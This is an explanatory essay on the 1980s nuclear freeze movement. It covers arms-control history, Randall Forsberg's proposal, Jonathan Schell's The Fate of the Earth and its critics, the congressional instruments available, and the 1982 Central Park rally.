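# The Fate of the Earth, the Nuclear Freeze Movement and Its Record in Congress

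## The 1982 arms race, the freeze proposal and what Congress can enact

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, put it in writing in 1980. By 1982 the proposal had a national campaign and sponsors in both houses of Congress, and Jonathan Schell's book about nuclear extinction, *The Fate of the Earth*, was a bestseller. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate set the proposal aside that October.

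In *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) recommends the freeze campaign as the model for a movement against the companies racing to replace people with machines. Whether it is a good model depends on why the campaign had so much support but led to so little legislation. To understand that, readers need to know what the freeze would have stopped, why serious people thought it dangerous, and what Congress could have done about it.

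### Arms control by 1982

The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over long-range nuclear weapons since 1969, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first round ended in 1972 with two agreements, together called SALT I. One was a treaty on missile defenses, which, after a 1974 protocol, allowed each country a single defensive system with 100 launchers. The other, the Interim Agreement, capped the launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The ceilings were 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Freeze*, a brief for members of Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982).

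Critics called this a bad bargain for Washington because it left the United States with fewer launchers. The United States still had more warheads, because American engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a separate target. Much of the later quarrel over who was ahead came from mismatches like this one.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, set a common ceiling of 2,250 launchers, with lower limits on particular types and some restrictions on improving the weapons. It would have required significant Soviet cuts and very small American ones. The Senate never voted on it. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed it, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration. The Interim Agreement had already expired, but both countries kept observing its terms, and the United States promised not to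 undercut SALT II as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. So by 1982 the limits on long-range offensive weapons were voluntary, and either side could abandon them at any time.

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 as a harsh critic of SALT II. He left the treaty pending in the Senate but kept to its limits. In October 1981 he announced a program to modernize the long-range arsenal. It covered bombers, submarines, command systems, strategic defense, and the MX, a large land-based missile with multiple warheads. Lowenthal and Freedman put its projected cost at $180.2 billion over six years. Talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe (INF) were under way, but those on long-range weapons, which Reagan renamed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), did not open until the end of June 1982. He first proposed cutting ballistic-missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels,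 with no more than half of the remainder on land. Lowenthal and Freedman argue that his long delay in proposing anything left a void that the freeze's supporters filled.

### The "window of vulnerability"

The case for Reagan's buildup, and against a freeze, relied on a scenario in which Moscow used part of its land-based missile force, whose missiles carried many warheads each, to destroy most American missiles in their silos. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but their weapons lacked the accuracy to destroy hardened military targets. He could retaliate only against Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones, so he might do nothing. The period in which the Soviets could threaten this, before new American weapons arrived, was called the "window of vulnerability".

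Few people seem to have expected the attack. The larger worry, as Lowenthal and Freedman describe it, was that Soviet leaders could use the mere ability to launch one as political leverage over the United States and its allies. Skeptics replied that the surviving submarines and bombers were enough to deter anyone. Reagan confused the debate in March 1982 by telling reporters that the Soviet advantage lay in being able to absorb an American retaliatory strike and then hit again. Some who believed in the window of vulnerability criticized him for this, since it was a different claim from theirs.

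The Soviet Union led in launchers, missile payload and the total explosive power of its land-based force, which was also newer. The United States led in warheads and in the accuracy of its land-based missiles. Supporters of the freeze pointed out that it also had many more long-range bombers and a substantial lead in cruise missiles, according to *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 background chapter from the National Academies.

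*The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, instead compares what each side had recently built, counting three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least nineteen Soviet ones. *A perilous sense of security*, on the other side of the argument, acknowledges that the Soviet land-based force had been larger since 1969 but notes that the total American stockpile of strategic weapons had always been greater. All of these figures can be true, and which of them mattered was a matter of judgment about how a war might start and how frightened leaders would behave.

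The dispute over the nuclear balance mattered to the freeze because a freeze would preserve whatever balance existed when it began. Those who saw rough parity thought it was the right time to stop, while those who believed the United States was behind thought a freeze would make its inferiority permanent by blocking the weapons meant to correct it. Others agreed that the two sides were about equal overall but objected because some weapons on both sides were vulnerable to a first strike, and a freeze would forbid replacing them with less vulnerable ones.

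In March 1982, senators proposed two joint resolutions that differed on when a freeze should take effect. Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield wanted a freeze first and reductions afterwards. Henry Jackson and John Warner also called for a freeze, but only after both sides had come down to equal and much lower levels. Reagan endorsed the Jackson-Warner resolution, which would have allowed both the United States and the Soviet Union to go ahead with new weapons while they negotiated.

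The order mattered to the budget because at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion that Reagan requested for strategic forces in fiscal year 1983 would have gone to activities that a freeze affected.

### Forsberg's Call

Forsberg had come to the subject by accident. In 1968 she was living in Stockholm, where she took a temporary job as a typist at a new peace research institute and was astonished by what she was typing. She later studied military policy at MIT and founded a small research group, the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies.

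In December 1979 Forsberg gave a ten-minute speech to about 600 activists at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear coalition. The coalition's main groups were already promoting a moratorium on American production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them that if they made it apply to the Soviet Union as well, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." They asked her for a written proposal. In April 1980 her institute and three religious peace organizations (the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation) published it as a four-page pamphlet, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

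The central demand fits in a sentence: a mutual freeze on testing, production and deployment, as a first step toward reductions. No authoritative detailed text ever existed, but the National Academies chapter reconstructs Forsberg's version from the Call and from an article she wrote in 1982. Both countries would stop:

- producing uranium and plutonium for weapons;
- testing nuclear weapons and assembling new warheads;
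- testing, building and deploying missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads;
- testing, building and deploying additional aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons.

Existing weapons could stay in service, with repairs and like-for-like replacement, until the two governments agreed to remove them. New submarines could replace old ones if they carried only existing missiles. The freeze would not cover air defenses and antisubmarine weapons that used no nuclear warheads. Critics objected that Soviet defenses would keep improving while the American bombers and submarines they were meant to stop could not. Aircraft able to carry either nuclear or conventional bombs were an acknowledged problem, and Forsberg offered several possible rules for them.

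Verification, or checking that each side was keeping its word, was the hardest practical problem. SALT had limited launchers largely because each country could count the other's from a distance. Under a freeze, deployment and full missile tests would also be fairly easy to monitor, but factory production and component testing would not. One suggested remedy was on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had often resisted. Supporters of the freeze answered that a total ban is in some ways easier to define than a partial one, since negotiators need not spell out what remains allowed.

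This detail was not meant to win over the public. Forsberg thought that both small and utopian demands had failed to move people. A campaign against a single weapon drew its supporters into technical arguments and usually asked the United States to act alone, which put most Americans off, while total disarmament sounded unattainable. A proposal between the two that bound both sides might bring in people who had never been activists. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral," she says in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she also argued that people who hear only about the danger of nuclear war sink into despair, but those who also hear about a concrete first step will work for it.

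The idea of a freeze was older than Forsberg's pamphlet. The United States had proposed a partial one to Moscow in 1964, but the Soviet government refused because it said the freeze would lock in Soviet inferiority. In 1982 Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in American inferiority. In 1970 the Senate passed a resolution calling on the president to propose an immediate suspension of further strategic weapons development. Forsberg added a plan for building a constituency. With the activist George Sommaripa she drew up a strategy for 1980 to 1984 that began with peace groups, went on to major interest groups and a campaign to educate Middle America, and reached electoral politics only at the end. The early campaign deliberately avoided lobbying in Washington.

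Forsberg always denied that Reagan had created her movement, and the dates support her. The pamphlet came out seven months before his election, and she wrote it because a treaty she considered weak had failed to reach a vote. Reagan had more to do with the movement's growth. The National Academies chapter lists among the causes his administration's early statements about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, its calls for far more defense spending, and its slowness in opening talks.

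Voters first considered the freeze in November 1980, when Randy Kehler, a former schoolteacher and Vietnam draft resister, and other local activists put it on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It passed by 59 percent to 41. According to Lovely, Reagan carried these districts on the same day, so a fair number of people must have voted for both. That was encouraging for a campaign that wanted to reach beyond the left, and Time dates the proposal's wide support from this result. But the vote covered only three districts in one state, and the question did not ask voters to choose between the freeze and any particular weapon.

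### What Congress can enact

The freeze Forsberg wanted required an agreement between Washington and Moscow, which Congress could not sign because the Constitution leaves such negotiations to the president. Forsberg came to see this as a trap her movement had walked into. In her American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, she said that on such matters Congress "really does have to defer to the President". Some senators objected even to Congress giving advice. In September 1982 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee declared that a much milder resolution, which commended Reagan's START proposal and never mentioned a freeze, was an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power.

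Congress has several instruments, though, and they differ greatly in legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) describes the basic forms, and the Constitution sets the voting thresholds.

| Measure | Who must agree | Can it bind officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution | A majority of one house | No; it governs that house's own affairs or states its opinion |
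| Concurrent resolution | A majority of each house | No; it never goes to the president |
| Joint resolution | A majority of each house and the president | Yes, if its words command something |
| Bill | A majority of each house and the president | Yes, if its words command something |
| Treaty | The president, and two thirds of the senators present | Yes, once ratified |

If the president vetoes a bill or joint resolution, it becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each house pass it again. If every member votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A treaty needs no vote in the House, but 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present.

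A funding restriction is a clause in a bill or joint resolution that forbids or limits money for a named activity. Congress most often attaches one to a spending or defense authorization law. Funding restrictions are useful for arms control because even a president who refuses to negotiate cannot lawfully spend money on a test that Congress has forbidden him to fund. Lawmakers can also make the ban conditional, so that it applies only while the other country also refrains.

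A measure can therefore fail to bind anyone in two ways. The more familiar is that it never becomes law, because only one house passes it or because the president vetoes it and Congress lacks the votes to override. It then has no legal effect, however strict its wording.

A measure can also become law and still require nothing. Congress often includes a "sense of Congress" provision in a larger bill to record an opinion. Such a provision has no force of law even after the bill is enacted, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* explains. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution was a joint resolution, so it could have become law. But its operative words were that the two countries should "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. If Reagan had signed it, he could have kept building the MX without violating it.

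More votes can fix the first failure, but the second requires different wording. Members of Congress find it harder to vote to cut a weapon's funding than to vote for a statement of hope.

### Timeline, 1980 to 1987

- January 1980: Carter asks the Senate to suspend consideration of SALT II.
- April 1980: Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups publish the Call.
- November 1980: Three Massachusetts districts approve a freeze; Reagan wins the presidency.
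- March 1981: Peace groups meeting in Washington adopt the freeze as their common strategy.
- October 2, 1981: Reagan announces his strategic weapons program.
- March 10, 1982: Kennedy and Hatfield introduce their freeze resolution.
- June 12, 1982: A vast crowd rallies for disarmament in New York's Central Park.
- June 29, 1982: START opens.
- August 5, 1982: The House replaces a freeze resolution with a substitute, 204 to 202.
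- November 2, 1982: Freeze measures win in 25 of the 28 places where they are on the ballot.
- May 4, 1983: The House passes an amended, nonbinding freeze resolution, 278 to 149.
- October 31, 1983: The Senate votes 58 to 40 to table a freeze amendment.
- December 1983: The campaign decides to seek funding restrictions.
- November 1984: Reagan wins reelection.
- March 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
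- December 1987: Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty.

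## What Jonathan Schell's The Fate of the Earth argued, and what it set in motion

The best-known account of why the demands in Forsberg's Call mattered came from Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at The New Yorker who had earlier reported on the Vietnam War. The magazine ran his three essays on February 1, 8 and 15, 1982, and Knopf published them as a book, *The Fate of the Earth*, on April 26. Schell (1982) relied on interviews with scientists and a handful of official studies, mainly a standard government handbook on nuclear weapons, a 1979 report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and a 1975 report from the National Academy of Sciences on the worldwide effects of nuclear war.

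His argument has six steps:

1. A full-scale nuclear war could damage the natural environment so badly that human beings could no longer live in it.
2. Nobody can prove that this would happen, and nobody can rule it out.
3. Extinction differs in kind from mass death, because it also cancels every future generation.
4. People must therefore act as though a nuclear war were certain to end the species.
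5. Humanity cannot unlearn how to build the bomb, so destroying the weapons would not end the danger.
6. What has to change is the system of sovereign states that rely on war, or the threat of it, to settle their disputes.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others, as his critics did.

### The physical case for extinction

Schell imagined a Soviet attack on the United States with 10,000 megatons, or 800,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Sixty percent of Americans lived in urban areas that covered only 18,000 square miles. By his calculation, 300 one-megaton bombs could kill everyone there, which would leave 97 percent of the attacking force for other targets. If all the bombs burst at ground level and the fallout spread evenly, people across the country would receive an average dose of more than 10,000 rems of radiation in the first week. Government experiments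 had found that most mammals die at doses between a few hundred and a thousand rems, while many insects and grasses survive several thousand or more. Schell therefore titled his first essay "A Republic of Insects and Grass".

Schell thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that the explosions and radiation would kill everyone directly. His argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction depended on the damage it would do to the planet as a whole, above all to the ozone layer. A nuclear fireball burns nitrogen in the air, producing nitrogen oxides. The heat of a large explosion carries these into the stratosphere, where they destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The 1975 report estimated that 10,000 megatons would remove 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 percent over the Southern.

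At the top of that range, people could get a disabling sunburn in ten minutes. Animals might go blind, crops would scald, and the single-celled organisms that support the ocean food chain might die in large numbers. Schell also expected slight cooling, about one degree Fahrenheit from the loss of ozone and another from dust and smoke.

Schell was frank about how little anyone knew about the effects of a nuclear war. Scientists have only one earth and cannot test a nuclear war on it. The effects of nuclear weapons had also repeatedly surprised them. A 1954 test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on islanders and American servicemen who were supposedly at a safe distance. Around 1960, scientists realized that the electromagnetic pulse from explosions had been knocking out equipment near test sites, and they recognized the threat to ozone only in the 1970s. Schell reasonably concluded that the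 list of known effects was probably still incomplete.

Schell also concluded that people would tend to underestimate the harm, because the effects would multiply one another. This argument is weaker, since effects can also offset one another. In his own account, ozone loss would warm the ground by letting in more sunlight but also cool it in another way. Michael McElroy, a Harvard physicist he consulted, told him that estimates of the damage to ozone had fallen after 1975 before rising again.

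### Brian Martin's objection

Brian Martin, a mathematician at the Australian National University who was active in the peace movement, had read the same studies and found nothing in them to suggest that extinction was more than a remote possibility. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin (1983) accused Schell of choosing the worst interpretation at each point and then dropping the qualifications. He submitted the paper to three magazines, but none published it.

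Martin's best points concern numbers. Schell had written that about 11,500 megatons of Soviet weapons could reach the United States. Martin put the whole Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons and doubted that even half would arrive, after losses to American attack and mechanical failure. Weapons used on American targets also could not be used on Europe, China and Japan. And both countries were replacing their largest warheads with more numerous smaller ones, whose fireballs do not rise high enough to put much nitrogen oxide in the stratosphere. So the main mechanism in Schell's account was already becoming less important when he described it. As for blindness, sunlight at the equator passes through about half as much ozone as at middle latitudes, and people and animals there do not go blind more often.

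Martin estimated that a nuclear war might kill 500 million people directly, and several hundred million more if farming or the economy broke down. About four billion would survive, most of them uninjured. He thought 500 million deaths were reason enough to oppose preparations for nuclear war.

Some of Martin's criticism is mistaken. He treats direct killing as one of Schell's two grounds for extinction, though Schell had said that it would almost certainly not kill everyone. Martin also argues that an ordinary American basement would cut the radiation by a factor of ten or more. But a tenth of Schell's average dose is 1,000, which by Martin's own figure kills everyone exposed to it. His case for survivors therefore also depends on his other points, that many bombs would burst in the air and that fallout would land unevenly.

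The charge that Schell drops his qualifications is fair in places. At the end of the first essay, he says that it would be a misrepresentation to call extinction certain. He lists ways humanity might escape it: the war might never come, the two sides might hold weapons back, the damage might be moderate, or nature might prove resilient. He allows that these are grounds for thinking extinction unlikely. A hundred pages later, he writes that in a war between the superpowers "not only the adversaries but also the world's bystanders will vanish." Yet elsewhere in the same essay he again says only that a war "might" end the species. His considered view was that extinction was possible, but he often made stronger claims.

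### What nuclear winter did to the argument

In mid-1982, too late for Schell's book, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper subtitled "Twilight at Noon". They argued that smoke from cities and forests set alight by a nuclear war would block the sun. Martin reports their estimate that the smoke would cut sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150 for several months, which could destroy a summer's crops. Martin spent one paragraph on it and did not change his estimate of the survivors. Schell had estimated that smoke and dust together would cool the earth by one degree.

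Research on the effects of nuclear war soon centered on smoke. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model in which a 5,000-megaton war drove temperatures in the interior of the northern continents far below freezing, even in summer, an effect they called nuclear winter. Three years later, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic three-dimensional model, found milder cooling, and judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable.

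Later studies were pessimistic again. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that soot from a large war would stay in the stratosphere for years, cooling the planet by seven or eight degrees Celsius on average. Lili Xia and colleagues extended this work to food supplies in 2022, estimating that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people by famine, most of them in countries that no bomb had hit. Charles Bardeen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that soot would also heat the stratosphere and speed up the reactions that destroy ozone, removing up to 75 percent of it worldwide. Unlike the mechanism Schell described, this one does not require very large warheads.

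All of these estimates depend on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, and researchers still disagree about both. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere than Robock's group had assumed. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published by the National Academies in 2025, found large gaps in knowledge at every stage, from what would burn to how ecosystems and societies would respond. The United Nations has since appointed a scientific panel to review the question, and the panel's report is due in 2027.

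So the research has narrowed the disagreement between Schell and Martin. Martin seems to have been badly wrong that people far from the explosions would mostly be safe. But none of this work predicts that everyone would die. Even in Xia's worst case, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their populations. For humans to go extinct, something else would have to kill the survivors, such as a collapse of the societies that still had food, and nobody has a good way of estimating how likely that is. Nobody has shown that extinction is likely, but Schell's claim that it cannot be ruled out still stands, though the mechanism is no longer the one he described.

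### Why extinction would be a separate loss

Much of the book's second essay argues that extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths. Schell asks readers to compare two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and their descendants may repopulate the earth. In the other, a substance sterilizes everyone and does no other harm, so the species ends without anyone dying early. Anyone who considers this a terrible loss must be judging it by something other than the number of deaths.

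Schell thought the losses from human extinction would include what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the "common world": the institutions, art, knowledge and language that people inherit and pass on. This world survives any individual's death, but extinction would end it and keep future generations from being born into it.

Schell himself asked against whom such a crime is committed, since people who never come into existence cannot complain of it. He argued that ordinary standards of good and bad assume that human beings exist, so they cannot be used to measure the loss of all human beings. He appealed instead to something like the love that leads parents to want a child before there is any child to love. He did not claim that unconceived people have rights, and he accepted that saving future generations means giving them suffering as well as happiness.

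This argument will not persuade someone who thinks morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. But the comparison has lasted. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit similarly compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody, and he thought the difference between them was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. A reader can reject all of this reasoning and still want to prevent nuclear war, as Martin did.

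### From possible to certain

The book's urgency depends on Schell's next argument. He says that the chance of extinction may be small, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity." He claims that a possible extinction and a certain one are morally the same, though they are very different scientifically.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, a policy with a 2 percent chance of causing it over a century has the same infinite expected loss as one with a 1 percent chance, and there is no way to prefer the safer policy. Schell's rule would also exclude disarmament, which carries some risk of extinction because a country might cheat or several might race to rearm in a crisis.

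Schell's argument works better if the stake is enormous but finite. Halving even a small risk would then justify large sacrifices. But this version depends on probabilities again, because one must ask which policy lowers the risk and by how much. Henry Jackson and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, also said they wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they disagreed with its supporters on that question.

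Schell's second reason for urgency was that a nuclear war "will occur", he wrote, unless the world got rid of its nuclear arsenals. This argument does not depend on infinite stakes. He could point to three recent false alarms that had put American forces on the early stages of alert. A faulty computer chip caused two of them, and the third happened because someone loaded a tape of a simulated attack by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of a nuclear war at between one in three and even.

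Repeated risks add up. If the chance of war stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37 percent, and over a long enough period it would approach zero. This holds only if the yearly chance does not keep falling, and better warning systems or friendlier governments could lower it. Still, the argument from repeated risk is a sounder basis for alarm than the multiplication of infinities, and it applies even to a war that leaves survivors.

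### Knowledge, sovereignty and the place of a freeze

To show why disarmament alone would not be enough, Schell imagines a world council with unlimited power. It destroys all nuclear weapons, but governments can rebuild them within months. It then destroys the factories, the factories that make the factories, and finally the manuals, but physicists could still rewrite the manuals. Schell also proposes a clock that shows how long people can be sure they have left. With missiles ready to launch, it stands at midnight. Storing the warheads elsewhere would move it back by the time needed to remount them, and destroying them would move it back by the time needed to build new ones.

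The physics is permanent, but a bomb requires more than physics. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons design also depends on practical skill, which can disappear if nobody uses it. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and easier to control than an idea. Measures short of a new world order could therefore gain a good deal of time, and Schell's argument allows for such delay.

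In the third essay, Schell criticizes nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by ensuring that enough weapons would survive it to destroy the attacker. He thought the policy contradictory because everyone had to believe that retaliation would follow an attack, even though it would achieve nothing by then. Governments also wanted to use their weapons for more than preventing nuclear war. In January 1980, President Carter had promised to defend the Persian Gulf by any means necessary, which in practice included nuclear weapons. Schell compares the nuclear powers to people in a room with one bomb, each holding a switch. They reassure one another that nobody would be mad enough to set it off, then threaten to do so whenever they quarrel over property.

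Schell argued that nations were risking humanity to protect their sovereignty, and he wanted them to give it up. If they abolished nuclear weapons but kept their armies, the side losing a conventional war would be tempted to build the bomb again. So they would have to give up conventional weapons too, and find a peaceful way to make the decisions they had previously made by fighting. He left the design of that system to others.

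Most reviewers disagreed with Schell on this point. Kirkus Reviews praised the writing but noted that he had no proposals for bringing any of this about. Theodore Draper attacked his reasoning on deterrence in "How Not to Think About Nuclear War", published in The New York Review of Books in July 1982. Draper preferred "minimum deterrence", a much smaller force that could still make an attack suicidal. Defenders of deterrence could also point out, as Schell himself does, that in thirty-six years no two nuclear powers had gone to war with each other, even with conventional weapons. Martin took the opposite view from most reviewers, judging Schell right about the state and wrong about the science. But he complained that by writing "we" throughout, Schell excused the officials and institutions that benefited from the arms race.

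Schell later decided that nuclear disarmament could come before world government. According to a 2020 reassessment in The New Republic, he proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries scrap their nuclear weapons while keeping their sovereignty, their conventional forces and the ability to rebuild. Inspectors would watch for cheating, and the knowledge that a victim could rearm would discourage it. The historian Martin Sherwin, interviewed in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, describes the sequel as an answer to complaints that the first book had no road map.

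A freeze would have changed much less than either plan. It would have left in place about fifty thousand warheads, the two governments that owned most of them, and the policy of deterrence. By Schell's own measure, it would have gained no time, because the missiles would still have been on their launchers.

Schell does recommend a freeze four pages from the end of the book. After comparing humanity to passengers on a bus speeding toward a cliff, he writes that "at a minimum" the world needs to freeze further deployment of nuclear weapons. Unlike Forsberg's freeze, his would cover every country, including those that had no nuclear weapons yet, but it leaves out testing and production, which hers included. He adds that cutting the arsenals would be even better, and cites the diplomat George Kennan's proposal to halve those of the superpowers.

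Schell saw no conflict between small steps and large ones. Earlier in the book he likens arms control agreements to an aspirin for a patient who needs surgery, and says the nurse and the surgeon have nothing to argue about unless the nurse claims the aspirin is enough. But he worried that people would mistake the first step for a solution.

Members of Congress could do little with most of this. The book contains no draft resolution, no discussion of which weapons to stop funding, and only general advice to ordinary readers, such as starting with "a phone call to a friend". It gave people who read it in May 1982 a reason to care about nuclear weapons, but it didn't explain what to ask a senator for or how to distinguish a binding measure from one that only expressed a hope.

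### The other nuclear books of 1982

In March 1982, Time counted some 40 new books on nuclear issues due before the end of the year. Later that year, in a review of two such books, Time (1982) put the number of books on the subject in print at about 250, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier.

Roger Molander, who had founded an education group called Ground Zero, wrote *Nuclear War: What's in It for You?*, a primer that Pocket Books rushed out in 100,000 paperback copies. Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield promoted their resolution in the paperback *Freeze! How You Can Help Prevent Nuclear War*, which was closer to a campaign manual than anything Schell wrote. Kennan collected his criticisms of American policy in *The Nuclear Delusion*.

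The journalist Robert Scheer's *With Enough Shovels* probably did the most direct harm to the administration, because it quoted the administration's own officials. T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, had told Scheer that Americans could survive by digging holes, covering them with doors and piling dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone's going to make it," he said, as quoted in The New Republic. Schell argued that people who thought this way were dreaming.

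Crutzen and Birks's paper had far fewer readers than any of these bestsellers, but it did more than all of them to change what scientists thought a nuclear war would do.

### Did the book start the movement?

Schell's book was a success. In March, a month before it came out in hardcover, Time called it one of the most talked-about books of the year. Time's review, *The Fate of the Earth*, printed two weeks before publication, called it a "highbrow blockbuster" and "powerful but flawed". The book had reached a third printing by the end of April. It entered the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list on May 9 at number seven, peaked at number three, and stayed for 18 weeks, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *The Fate of the Earth*.

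Reviews of *The Fate of the Earth* were more divided than its later reputation suggests. The New York Times called it "an event of profound historical moment", according to the German Historical Institute's *The Fate of the Earth Revisited*, which also lists the book's prize nominations, including the Pulitzer. The libertarian magazine Reason titled its review *Irresponsible Warnings*. Two years later, another critic wrote in The New York Review of Books that specialists and popular writers had been describing the same danger for over two decades, and that Schell sounded as if he had just discovered it.

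People have since made larger claims for the book. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The energy crisis* (2009), it revived the antinuclear movement with "its rallying call for a nuclear freeze". In a tribute that Library of America quotes, Bill McKibben, a climate writer and friend of Schell's, credited the book with an "outsized role in catalyzing" the freeze movement. Stanford University Press's description of its edition, *The Fate of the Earth and The Abolition*, says only that the two books helped focus national attention on the movement.

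Schell did not start the freeze movement, which was already under way when his first essay appeared in February 1982. Forsberg's pamphlet was almost two years old by then, and the western Massachusetts votes had taken place fifteen months earlier. On the book's second page, Schell himself says that public opinion in Europe and the United States has recently been "stirring awake", which places the awakening before his own intervention. The book devotes one sentence to the freeze proposal, so it is wrong to describe it as a rallying call for a freeze. Schell seems to have had little to do with the campaign. The New Republic describes him as keeping his distance from movement politics and hoping for a change of heart on the scale of the turn against slavery.

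McKibben's claim that the book was a catalyst is harder to judge, because a book can speed up a movement that has already begun. The timing fits the claim. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution 23 days after the last of the essays appeared, and the book was near its peak on the bestseller list when the crowd gathered in Central Park on June 12. Demonstrations and protest groups borrowed its title. It also helped people who found missile counts tedious talk about the arms race in terms of children and future generations.

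But the same alarm could have produced both the bestseller and the crowds. Time attributed both the sudden appetite for nuclear books and the new votes for freeze resolutions to Reagan officials who kept saying that a nuclear war might be winnable. Publishers must have commissioned many of those 40 books before they could have read Schell's, which suggests that they already expected an audience. His book probably enlarged that audience in the spring of 1982. There is no good evidence of how many readers it turned into activists, or that it changed a vote in Congress.

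## What the rally, the ballot measures and the polls measured

By the end of 1982, the freeze campaign could claim far more supporters than Schell had readers. Hundreds of thousands had marched in New York, voters had approved a freeze in most places that voted on one, and pollsters were finding support of around 70 percent. Campaigners tended to cite the three together, but they involved different people doing different things, from spending a whole Saturday marching to taking a few seconds to tell a pollster they favored a freeze.

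### The crowd in Central Park

Organizers held the march on June 12, 1982, a few days after the United Nations opened its Second Special Session on Disarmament. WNYC (2015), a New York public radio station, describes morning speeches near the UN, a march across town, and an afternoon of speeches and music on the Great Lawn in Central Park. The speakers included Forsberg and Helen Caldicott, the pediatrician who led Physicians for Social Responsibility. A second rally took place in San Francisco the same day.

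Nobody knows how many people came to the rally. Two student reporters put the crowd at more than half a million in *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally* (Chapman and Kramer, 1982). Montgomery's New York Times report, *Throngs fill Manhattan to protest nuclear weapons* (1982), gave the figure as hundreds of thousands. According to Leon's *1982 anti nuclear protests*, the police estimated that over 750,000 people were in the park by mid-afternoon. A million has since become the usual figure. The Museum of the City of New York's *Nuclear Disarmament* uses it, and Deutchman, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says "more than one million".

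The police figure is implausible if it counts only people near the stage. The oval of the Great Lawn covers about 13 acres, which would hold roughly 115,000 people at five square feet each. Most of the crowd must have been elsewhere in the park or on the avenues, which Leon describes as full. The total can't be estimated much more precisely than half a million to a million. The common claim that this was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then depends on one of the higher figures, since some estimates of the November 1969 march on Washington against the Vietnam War also reach half a million.

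*Disarmament Rally #55* (1982), a recording of the live coverage, gives the event's full official name, which called for freezing and reducing nuclear arms and moving military money to "Human Needs". The broad coalition behind it included religious pacifists, professional associations and the US Peace Council, whose head, Michael Myerson, had taken the job at the request of the Communist Party. In *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York’s Central Park*, Myerson (2022) remembers swearing at Mayor Ed Koch as the highlight of the whole affair.

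The organizers also quarreled. Black activists and their allies wanted a larger share of the leadership, and some groups wanted the rally to oppose American military intervention abroad as well as nuclear weapons. Several of the bigger peace organizations feared that extra demands would drive away people who agreed with them only about the bomb. The historian Vincent Intondi describes the dispute in *African Americans Against the Bomb* (2015).

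Opponents used the far left's presence against the movement. In October, in a clip that opens The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's honest supporters. The charge had some effect. In a December poll of 1,019 registered voters, Time found that 39 percent believed foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, although the magazine called the accusation "totally unsupported". Only 32 percent saw the freeze as the genuine grass-roots drive its supporters believed it to be. The figure had been 38 percent in June, the month of the rally, so even then most respondents did not share the supporters' view.

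Coretta Scott King told the crowd that the message "must get through to the White House and Capitol Hill", according to Chapman and Kramer's report, and Forsberg urged people to go home and organize. But the rally's demands gave them little to take to a member of Congress. A freeze and a reduction both required a deal with Moscow. Congress could have transferred funds by itself, but the demand for a transfer did not specify which weapons should lose funding.

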